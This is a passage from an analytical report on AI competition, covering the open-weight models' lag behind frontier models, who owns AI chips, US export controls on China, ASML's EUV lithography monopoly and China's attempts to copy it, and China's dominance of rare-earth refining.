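AISI concluded that the lag had narrowed to between four and seven months, from the six to ten it had measured through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may stall in them by losing track of a long plan rather than from a lack of hacking skill. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

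Later tests were less favourable to the followers. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on Epoch's hacking index, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it was the strongest open-weight model yet at exploiting software flaws but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

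### What a benchmark lag misses

A lag in months shows how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's, but not how much better the leader's current model is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, had matched a GPT model from only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60. If the leader starts improving faster, a follower who stays four months behind falls further behind in ability.

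Benchmark scores can also overstate what a copy can do. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that a popular index misrepresents the frontier. He expects open models to stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful and results are easy to check, but to keep trailing elsewhere because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

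On the other hand, a copy that is months behind the leading model may be good enough for its purpose and much cheaper, so its owner may have little reason to care who leads. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro. But matching a model does not give a country the data centres to run it widely or the businesses to use it, and RAND warns that those gaps may persist even when models become similarly capable.

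### A forecast that nobody could catch up

In an investor presentation that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, Anthropic forecast that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles.

No single company has pulled away so far. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks. By the time an open-weight model caught up with a leader, the lead would typically have changed twice. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 153.5 for 23 days before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it with 154.2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February, and two weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7.

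These margins are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 154.4 to 164.9, and its range for GPT-5.4 Pro is almost the same. Some of the 17 changes may therefore be statistical noise. Even if they are, the forecast is still wrong, because companies that are nearly tied are close enough to catch each other.

However, the forecast was about companies, so it would still be right if a small group stayed close together and everybody else fell behind. It would be wrong if companies outside the group caught up, and the evidence on that is mixed. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, within three points of GPT-5.4 Pro. Both companies could spend enormous sums on chips. The Chinese developers, with much less computing power, have kept within months of the leaders without overtaking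 them.

It is too early to say whether the forecast is right, because it also covers what happens after the models of 2025 and 2026. The evidence up to mid-2026 mainly counts against the idea that the lead would already be out of reach.

### Why the lag could grow

Every measurement so far depends on the leading companies releasing their models. Edwards and Emberson point out that they don't always release their most capable ones, for reasons of safety, profit or competition. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind that has no score on the index. If companies withheld more of their best models, the published lag could stay at four months while the real lag grew.

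Companies can also make a model harder to copy by withholding it, because competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use. Companies that sell a model can limit access to selected customers. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement against distillation to make it slower and more expensive, but not to stop it where a state supports it. A leader that withholds its best model can still use it to speed up its own research.

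Ho sees the gap in computing power as the larger threat to followers. American companies are building data centres faster than Chinese companies can easily match under export controls on chips. He thinks the lag between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about later years. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening.

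Others expect the gap to shrink. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that companies now make much of their progress by further training existing models. He put the gap at three to six months, but he drew on Epoch AI's research, so his figure is not independent evidence. AISI is more cautious. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. The open models in its July study had matched closed models from before those jumps, and AISI said this result did not predict whether later open models would match the jumps too.

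## The largest stocks of AI chips

A follower that has the leader's whole training recipe still needs computing power to use it, and computing power is a rival good. A data centre can move a chip from one company's job to another's in moments, but the chip can't do both jobs at once. Anthropic uses a single pool of chips for training, research and serving customers. It says in its share prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more than the pool could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Each chip it uses for research is therefore unavailable to paying customers.

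Factories can also make only a limited number of chips each year. In November 2026 Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, told investors that demand still exceeded supply. If one buyer gets more of a year's output, others get less. But unlike the hundred power sites in the earlier example, the supply of chips grows, so a buyer who gets none this year can try again next year.

### Who owns the chips

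*Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents because they differ in speed. A chip's value is the number of operations it can perform per second divided by the number for Nvidia's H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing three months for installation, Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million were running by then.

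The table shows ownership at that date. The totals for Google and China come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The figures for the other companies are also Epoch's, as reported on the website longform.social, and those companies' shares are their figures divided by 20 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
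| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | about 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | about 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | about 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | about 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | about 1 million | just over 5% |

The five American companies' combined share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI bases these estimates partly on analysts' guesses and counts each chip's rated speed, which the chip may not reach in practice.

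The companies that build frontier models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of the most computing power at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million and Anthropic with 1.2 million. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI owns very little of this hardware. By renting from Microsoft, Oracle and others, it increased its computing power about seventeenfold in two years.

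A late competitor can therefore enter the market without owning a chip, if someone will rent chips to it. But CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing power while developing rival models, and that its business could suffer if they cut off its access or raised the price.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 of the largest AI clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. About half the growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones. The clusters' hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, and the power they needed doubled annually. If performance kept growing at that pace, today's leading cluster would have less than half the performance of the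 leader a year later, and about a sixteenth after three years.

### Orders placed years ahead

The leaders can stay ahead by ordering early. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory beside it, and packaging to join them, and Nvidia has been ordering all three in advance. Its commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Long-term contracts for memory account for most of the latest increase. Nvidia expects to pay $203 billion of the total in its next financial year.

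Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports that Nvidia has a packaging agreement worth almost $3 billion with the American firm Amkor, and has arranged for the Taiwanese firm Kinsus to more than triple the capacity it reserves for Nvidia. These orders don't directly favour any one AI owner, since Nvidia sells to many, but they leave less packaging capacity for anyone who wants to make a competing chip. Customers who ordered early also get a better price, because Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour orders at the old prices and plans to charge more in its next financial year.

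Memory is the tightest of these supplies. The South Korean company SK Hynix makes about 57% of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. It has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030 (TechCentral, *More bad news for memory prices*, 2026). Chey Tae-won, who chairs the parent group, said that adding capacity to make silicon wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026).

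Both men sell memory, and customers who expect a long shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. The bank UBS makes a more modest forecast, that conventional memory will remain short until at least the second quarter of 2028. South Korea plans to double its production capacity within five years. Investors seem to doubt that demand will hold up. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, amid fears that spending on AI would slow.

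Revenue also sustains a lead. In early 2025 Anthropic earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, an increase it links to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. In the first half of 2026 it spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers and most of the rest on training and research. A competitor that didn't order in early 2025 could not have sold that capacity in 2026, and would therefore have had less money for its next order.

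Ordering early can also hurt the leader. Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). An earlier draft of the prospectus put the total at $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. If customers stop buying more, a follower with no such contracts could buy the surplus capacity cheaply.

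### What happens to a lead that its owner does not renew

AI chips go out of date quickly. The H100 accounted for more than half of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' data by July 2024. By January 2026, less than 10% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue came from the H100 and most came from the newer B300, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An old chip still calculates as fast as it did when new, but its owner falls behind because competitors' newer chips do more work with the same electricity and floor space.

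Suppose owner A has a million H100-equivalents and stops buying, while owner B has 250,000. Each year A loses 20% of its remaining chips to breakdowns and retirement, a rate consistent with Anthropic's five-year equipment leases. B's stock grows 2.5-fold a year after its own losses, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for leading clusters. In the last column, B grows by only 30% a year because others have already booked most of the memory.

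| | A | B, growing 2.5 times a year | B, growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| After one year | 800,000 | 625,000 | 325,000 |
| After two years | 640,000 | 1,560,000 | 423,000 |
| After three years | 512,000 | 3,910,000 | 549,000 |

In this example, B overcomes A's fourfold lead in about 15 months if it can buy freely, and in nearly three years if it cannot.

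To keep its fourfold lead over the fast-growing B, A would have to reach 2.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of the first year. It would need to buy 1.7 million, considerably more than the million it started with, and more than two thirds of its chips would then be less than a year old. A lead in chips thus depends mostly on this year's orders. An owner who could no longer pay for new chips or get them would lose its lead even if every old chip kept working.

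Better algorithms help the follower too, as DeepSeek's cheap training of V3 showed. Suppose the computing needed for a given result halves every year and both owners learn the new methods. If B can buy chips freely, it could then match what A's million chips could do at the start in about ten months instead of 18. But A can use the same methods, so they don't change the ratio between what the two owners can do at any given moment. Even with its stock shrinking by a fifth a year, A could do 60% more each year than the year before.

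Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, similarly argue that efficient designs such as DeepSeek's reduce the need for computing at the margin but leave the advantages of scale in place. They also cite economists who think these advantages may be temporary, because a small model trained on well-chosen data can beat a larger one.

### xAI buys its way in

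Elon Musk's company xAI started in 2023, years after OpenAI and Google had begun training large models, and tried to make up for the late start with money. According to Epoch AI, it was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the computing power it used. By March 2025 its Colossus cluster was the largest that Pilz and colleagues found. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips, which cost about $7 billion, and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. Four months later, roughly two years after it started, xAI had a model that matched OpenAI's o3.

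xAI had the largest cluster but not the most computing power overall. At the end of 2025 it was probably fifth among American developers, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of OpenAI's total. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since bought xAI, and raised $86 billion from a share sale in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). SpaceX now rents some of its chips to competitors, including Anthropic, which signed agreements between May and October 2026 that could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Presumably Anthropic can earn more from those chips than SpaceX could by using them for its own models. If so, xAI's late start did little to stop it from acquiring chips, and its harder problem was finding enough profitable work for them.

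Repeating this is getting more expensive. If the cost of the leading cluster keeps growing 1.9 times a year, a newcomer would need about $25 billion for the hardware in March 2027, compared with the $7 billion xAI needed two years earlier. Pilz and colleagues project a cost of $200 billion by June 2030. Nvidia's sales suggest that many buyers can still get chips. In the quarter to October 2026, its sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses almost tripled from a year earlier, while sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71%.

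### American export controls on China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from buying them to enter the field, as xAI did. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimated that smugglers still brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, though the figure is quite uncertain. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

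The American government loosened the controls in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, now two generations old, to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule tightened them again by limiting shipments to half the number Nvidia sold to American customers for use in the United States and requiring testing there, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May the government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

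Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not let them into the mainland. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips were equivalent to more than half of the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

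On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule to limit the renting of advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, less than half a per cent of Colossus's capacity. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company that files reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

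It is too soon to measure this rule's effects, but forecasts for Nvidia roughly indicate how much computing power it affects. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule will increase the stocks of China's competitors as well as limit China's.

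The earlier controls seem to have limited how many chips Chinese companies own more than how good their best models are. China's share of the world's computing power has fallen to just over 5%, according to Epoch AI, but its best open-weight models trail the American frontier by only months. The controls only partly explain the fall, since Beijing has turned chips away and American companies have been buying unusually fast. Epoch AI's figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

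The controls have also encouraged a Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. How quickly Huawei can increase its output depends largely on whether its manufacturers can get advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

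## Lithography machines that one company makes

The most advanced lithography machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and chipmakers use them for all of today's most advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of EUV machines, so the supply of the chips that AI owners compete for depends on it. China cannot buy the machines and is trying to copy them.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

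A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit from a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The chemicals change where the light falls, which leaves the pattern on the wafer, and the chipmaker repeats the process dozens of times to build up a chip. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) light in the most capable older machines has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), compared with 13.5 nanometres for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

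*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) explains why EUV light is hard to make and steer. Lasers vaporise 50,000 tiny drops of tin a second, and the hot plasma from each drop gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. A machine weighs about 180 tonnes and contains 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers. ASML reportedly makes only 15% of the machine itself. VerWey gives a price of $350 million in 2023, while Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) puts it at around $250 million.

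### How ASML's competitors dropped out

ASML did not pioneer the technology. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first images focused with EUV light at a meeting in 1986. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, he had read a paper by two other researchers about a new kind of mirror and realised that it might make such lithography possible. His audience was highly sceptical, and American government reviewers were just as negative about a similar proposal from Bell Laboratories that year.

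Researchers at an American government laboratory took up Kinoshita's work in 1988, and Intel, then the leading American chipmaker, began investing in 1992. When the government cut its funding in the mid-1990s, Intel kept the researchers together. In 1997 it formed a consortium called EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the government laboratories. This was a gamble, because an industry task force that year ranked EUV fourth among the technologies that might replace DUV.

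Canon and Nikon, both Japanese, led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s. Each had backed an alternative to EUV. Canon gave up on X-rays in 2001, and Nikon gave up on electron beams in 2005. The American government would not let the consortium license its results to Japanese equipment makers, and the consortium's former head later blamed this for the lack of competition in EUV. ASML joined the consortium in 1999 after promising to build a factory in the United States, buy 55% of the parts for its commercial EUV machines from American suppliers, and share the results of its European research. In 2001 it bought the last American lithography company, which had long supplied Intel.

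Equipment makers quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001, but the first pre-production model cost $120 million in 2010. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML was also short of cash, so in 2012 it sold shares to its largest customers to pay for the remaining research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC committed $1 billion each. The last big obstacle was the light source, and late that year ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, a Californian company developing one. The first products with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019.

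ASML won its monopoly by staying in after everyone else had left, not by being first. The Japanese pioneers lost, and an American decision about who could join the consortium helped ASML. Intel, the biggest backer, paid for much of the research, but Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV. Since 2019, any other company that wants to sell EUV machines has been a late entrant trying to copy ASML.

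### What a copier can read, and what it has to learn

Much of the knowledge behind extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is public, and one company's use of it doesn't prevent another's. Researchers published their results in journals, patents and conference papers throughout its development, and from 1999 they met every year at an international workshop. A newcomer also knows from the start that the method works, whereas in 2005, after two decades of research, one conference speaker still predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

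Even the people who had published the results found the machines hard to build. EUV LLC aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004, and Intel spent freely, but the first products did not appear until 2019. The light sources were too weak and wore out, the masks had defects, and the mirrors did not last. This resembles the lawn in Dierickx and Cool's story, which the visitor could not make grow faster by spending more. But part of the delay came from a lack of urgency, because chipmakers had found ways to print finer patterns with DUV light. A competitor trying to copy the machines under more pressure might move faster.

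Skill and suppliers are harder to get than papers. The German company Zeiss makes all the optics for ASML's EUV machines. The two companies have worked on EUV together since the late 1990s, and a single mirror can take months to produce. Many of the other suppliers have no obvious replacement. VerWey's list of known suppliers includes only two makers of the blank plates for masks, both Japanese. A competitor would have to replace thousands of such relationships, which ASML built with help from most of the industry.

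Former ASML employees take some of its skill with them. In 2019 China began offering semiconductor experts who worked abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, according to Reuters. Its recruits include Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Contracts and courts have done little to stop this. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

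### Why China cannot buy in

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and widened its own controls on chipmaking technology in 2022. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. It can still sell some DUV machines there under licence. China recently made up 36% of ASML's system sales, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*, but its share fell to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 as controls tightened.

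In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*), and some people in the industry ridiculed the idea. According to *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026), the machines travel in the holds of huge cargo planes and need extensive installation, calibration and servicing. ASML's own staff normally do the continuing maintenance that a smuggled machine would also need.

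Parts are easier to move than whole machines. Chinese buyers use second-hand markets to get parts from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide who is buying. Banks also regularly auction old chipmaking equipment. These sources give China equipment to take apart and study, but not a supply of new EUV machines.

### Printing the same layer several times

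The main substitute for EUV is to use DUV machines repeatedly. A chipmaker splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer, a technique called multi-patterning. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has used it since 2023 to make processors for Huawei's phones of the 7-nanometre generation. (The number is an industry label, not a measurement of any part of the chip.)

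ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 9 lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. Each extra step takes machine time, uses more chemicals and masks, and adds a chance of a defect. SMIC doesn't publish the yield of these chips, meaning the share that work. If every lithography step ruined 2% of the chips, 83% would still work after 9 steps, but only 50% after 34. In real factories the defect rate varies by step, but with equal care the longer route loses more chips.

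Substitution therefore works, but it costs more as the circuits get finer. An AI owner can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it has the factories and the electricity. China also has reason to worry about its supply of DUV machines, since Washington wants to restrict those too. By July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to get finer detail. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, thinks it could be the start of a second supply chain. A Korean specialist was unconvinced in October, because China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier and he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

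Huawei is trying to rely less on lithography. Its Logic Folding technique shortens the paths that signals take through a chip and packs the transistors more densely. According to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), Huawei already uses it in the processor of its Mate 90 Pro Max phone. Huawei's own target is to use this approach to reach a transistor density comparable to that of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, still calls EUV machines essential for modern phone processors, though he says many other components can do without them.

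### The prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and had finished it in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

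The project shows how a state tries to acquire skill quickly. Recruits worked under false names, and Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers across companies and research institutes. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components while a camera filmed each desk, and they earned bonuses for success. The people who described the project said that reverse-engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Optics remained the main weakness because researchers could not get mirrors like those from Zeiss.

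The target dates are for working chips from a prototype. ASML's machines reached that stage in 2008, more than a decade before any product made with them went on sale.

| Stage | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 2001 or 2006 | early 2025 |
| First test chips | 2008 | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 |
| First production machine shipped | 2013 | no date given |
| First products on sale | 2019 | no date given |

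ASML told Reuters that it had a working prototype in 2001, but VerWey writes that the company only assigned people to build one that year and needed five more years to finish.

If China makes its first chips between 2028 and 2030 and then takes as long as ASML did to reach the market, its products will appear between 2039 and 2041. If it takes half as long, they will appear in the mid-2030s. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, thinks a Chinese light source is technically feasible and only a matter of time, and notes that China isn't starting from zero. But China can't buy from Zeiss, as ASML could.

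The expected dates have not moved forward since then. Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines, but gave no date. At an industrial fair in Shanghai, the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, which it hopes to sell in three to five years. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, ASML's demonstration equipment used sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and later machines with 125 to 150 watts were still too weak for mass production. The comparison probably overstates Langdao's progress, because the company seems to have measured the light at the plasma, before any mirror had collected it. Langdao also did not switch the source on at the fair, so its figures are only the company's claims.

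Langdao claims that 90% of the system's components are Chinese. The other 10% are mainly key parts that it has trouble importing, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*, a Taiwanese news report. Chinese companies can make these parts too, but theirs are less stable.

Others are trying different designs. SiCarrier has pursued a light source that uses an electrical discharge as well as a laser. EUVIC Optics plans to replace the usual carbon dioxide lasers with solid-state ones and has built a prototype source, which its founder says is already good enough for inspecting chips. In November it raised about $7 million, according to the Russian article *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). That will not pay for a complete machine, since Intel alone approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992.

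Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Korean experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. They suspect that companies publicise prototypes to attract funding, and that Beijing wants to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. However, the secret project at the laboratory in Shenzhen may be further along than the prototypes shown at trade fairs.

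A wait of ten years or more would make EUV machines a non-replicable asset for most purposes. Two things could shorten the wait. If AI systems became good at engineering, they might speed up the work on optics and light sources, though the mirrors would still take months to make. The leader may also slow down. VerWey thinks the long run of ever-smaller transistors is nearing its end, even with EUV. If so, the leader's technology would barely advance while the follower caught up.

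### Who can refuse to sell

No AI company controls ASML. Nvidia designs chips, and TSMC manufactures them with machines it buys from ASML. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore depend on the same machines, and none of them can use ASML to shut out the others. ASML benefits from selling to every chipmaker it is allowed to supply. Its ability to meet demand was still limited in late 2026.

Governments can block sales of ASML's machines. The Netherlands decides whether ASML gets an export licence. The United States has influence through the American parts in the machines, many of which ASML promised to buy when it joined the consortium in 1999, and through Cymer's operations in California. Germany and Japan are home to suppliers that ASML would struggle to replace. Control over the machines therefore gives an advantage to countries more than to individual companies, and it has continued to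 restrict China because several governments have kept to roughly the same policy.

American legislators want to depend less on that agreement. In April 2026 they introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt restrictions like America's. If an ally refused, American agencies could themselves restrict exports of its chipmaking equipment, for instance if a machine contained American parts or its maker had used American technology, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). The bill would also cover immersion DUV machines and could stop ASML from servicing those already in China. At the end of November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which could pass in December.

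The Dutch government objects to a US bill to curb ASML's sales. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister warned parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The European Union's trade commissioner said that allies should agree on controls and not impose them on one another. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its business in 2026.

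In *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, Bakolia reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that restrictions that go too far would speed up China's development of rival machines. He has sales to protect, but the timing gives his argument some support, since China's recruitment drive began a year after the pressure on the Netherlands did. It isn't proof, because Beijing wanted to make its own chips anyway. A ban on DUV machines would also hurt Chinese chipmakers now, while a Chinese replacement for ASML's EUV machines is probably years away. Beijing has threatened to retaliate if the bill becomes law, and it controls a chokepoint of its own in rare earth refining.

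## China's hold on rare-earth refining

Rare earths are 17 metals that are hard to separate from one another because their chemistry is so similar. Permanent magnets account for about 95% of their consumption by value. Makers of cars, wind turbines, missiles and data-centre equipment need these magnets, which consist mainly of neodymium, praseodymium, iron and boron. Many also contain a little dysprosium or terbium, which helps them withstand heat.

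Despite their name, rare earths are fairly plentiful. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, estimates that China has about half of the world's known reserves and mined 270,000 of the 390,000 tonnes produced worldwide in 2025. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves but mined only 2,000 tonnes. The United States mined 45,500 tonnes in 2024 but made only 4,300 tonnes of compounds and metals. It exported 37,500 tonnes of ore and compounds that year, and China has supplied most of the refined rare earths that Americans import.

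China's share grows at each later stage of production. The table covers the four magnet elements and comes from *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy*, an analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. The last column shows how much of the 2035 demand outside China could be met by existing producers outside China, including their planned expansions.

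| Stage | China's share in 2024 | Demand outside China in 2035 that existing producers there could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | about 50% |
| Refining | 91% | about 25% |
| Magnet making | 94% | well below 20% |

China's share of refining has since fallen to 85% after new American projects opened and Malaysia increased its output, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026). If every planned project opens on time, the share will still be 70% in 2035.

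### Cheap refining and its costs

Mining companies crush the ore and concentrate it. A refinery separates the concentrate into individual oxides, and other plants turn those into metals, alloys and finally magnets. Separation produces large volumes of acidic waste. It also produces thousands of tonnes of mildly radioactive residue, because many of the ores contain thorium and uranium. Safe disposal is slow and expensive. According to Davis and Notoya's *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*, Chinese plants often operate under light regulation, and some illegally, and have created toxic waste sites. Their owners avoided disposal costs that foreign competitors had to pay, so they could sell for less.

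Low Chinese prices drove competitors out. The main American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, stopped mining in 2002 under pressure from those prices and the cost of handling its waste. China made about half of the world's high-performance magnets in 2005. As its share grew, its refineries gained experience and large customers nearby.

Much of the skill comes only with practice, like the assets Dierickx and Cool describe that a firm cannot build faster by spending more. Newcomers cannot learn from published chemistry exactly how to make magnets that meet a carmaker's specification. They also struggle to buy equipment. For one technique that improves magnet performance, only one supplier outside China sells the machines, which reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. China banned the export of its refining technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research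 Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

All this makes China's refineries expensive to copy. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that a mineral refinery costs 20% to more than 150% more to build outside the leading producing countries, and about 50% more to run.

### Japan after the 2010 embargo

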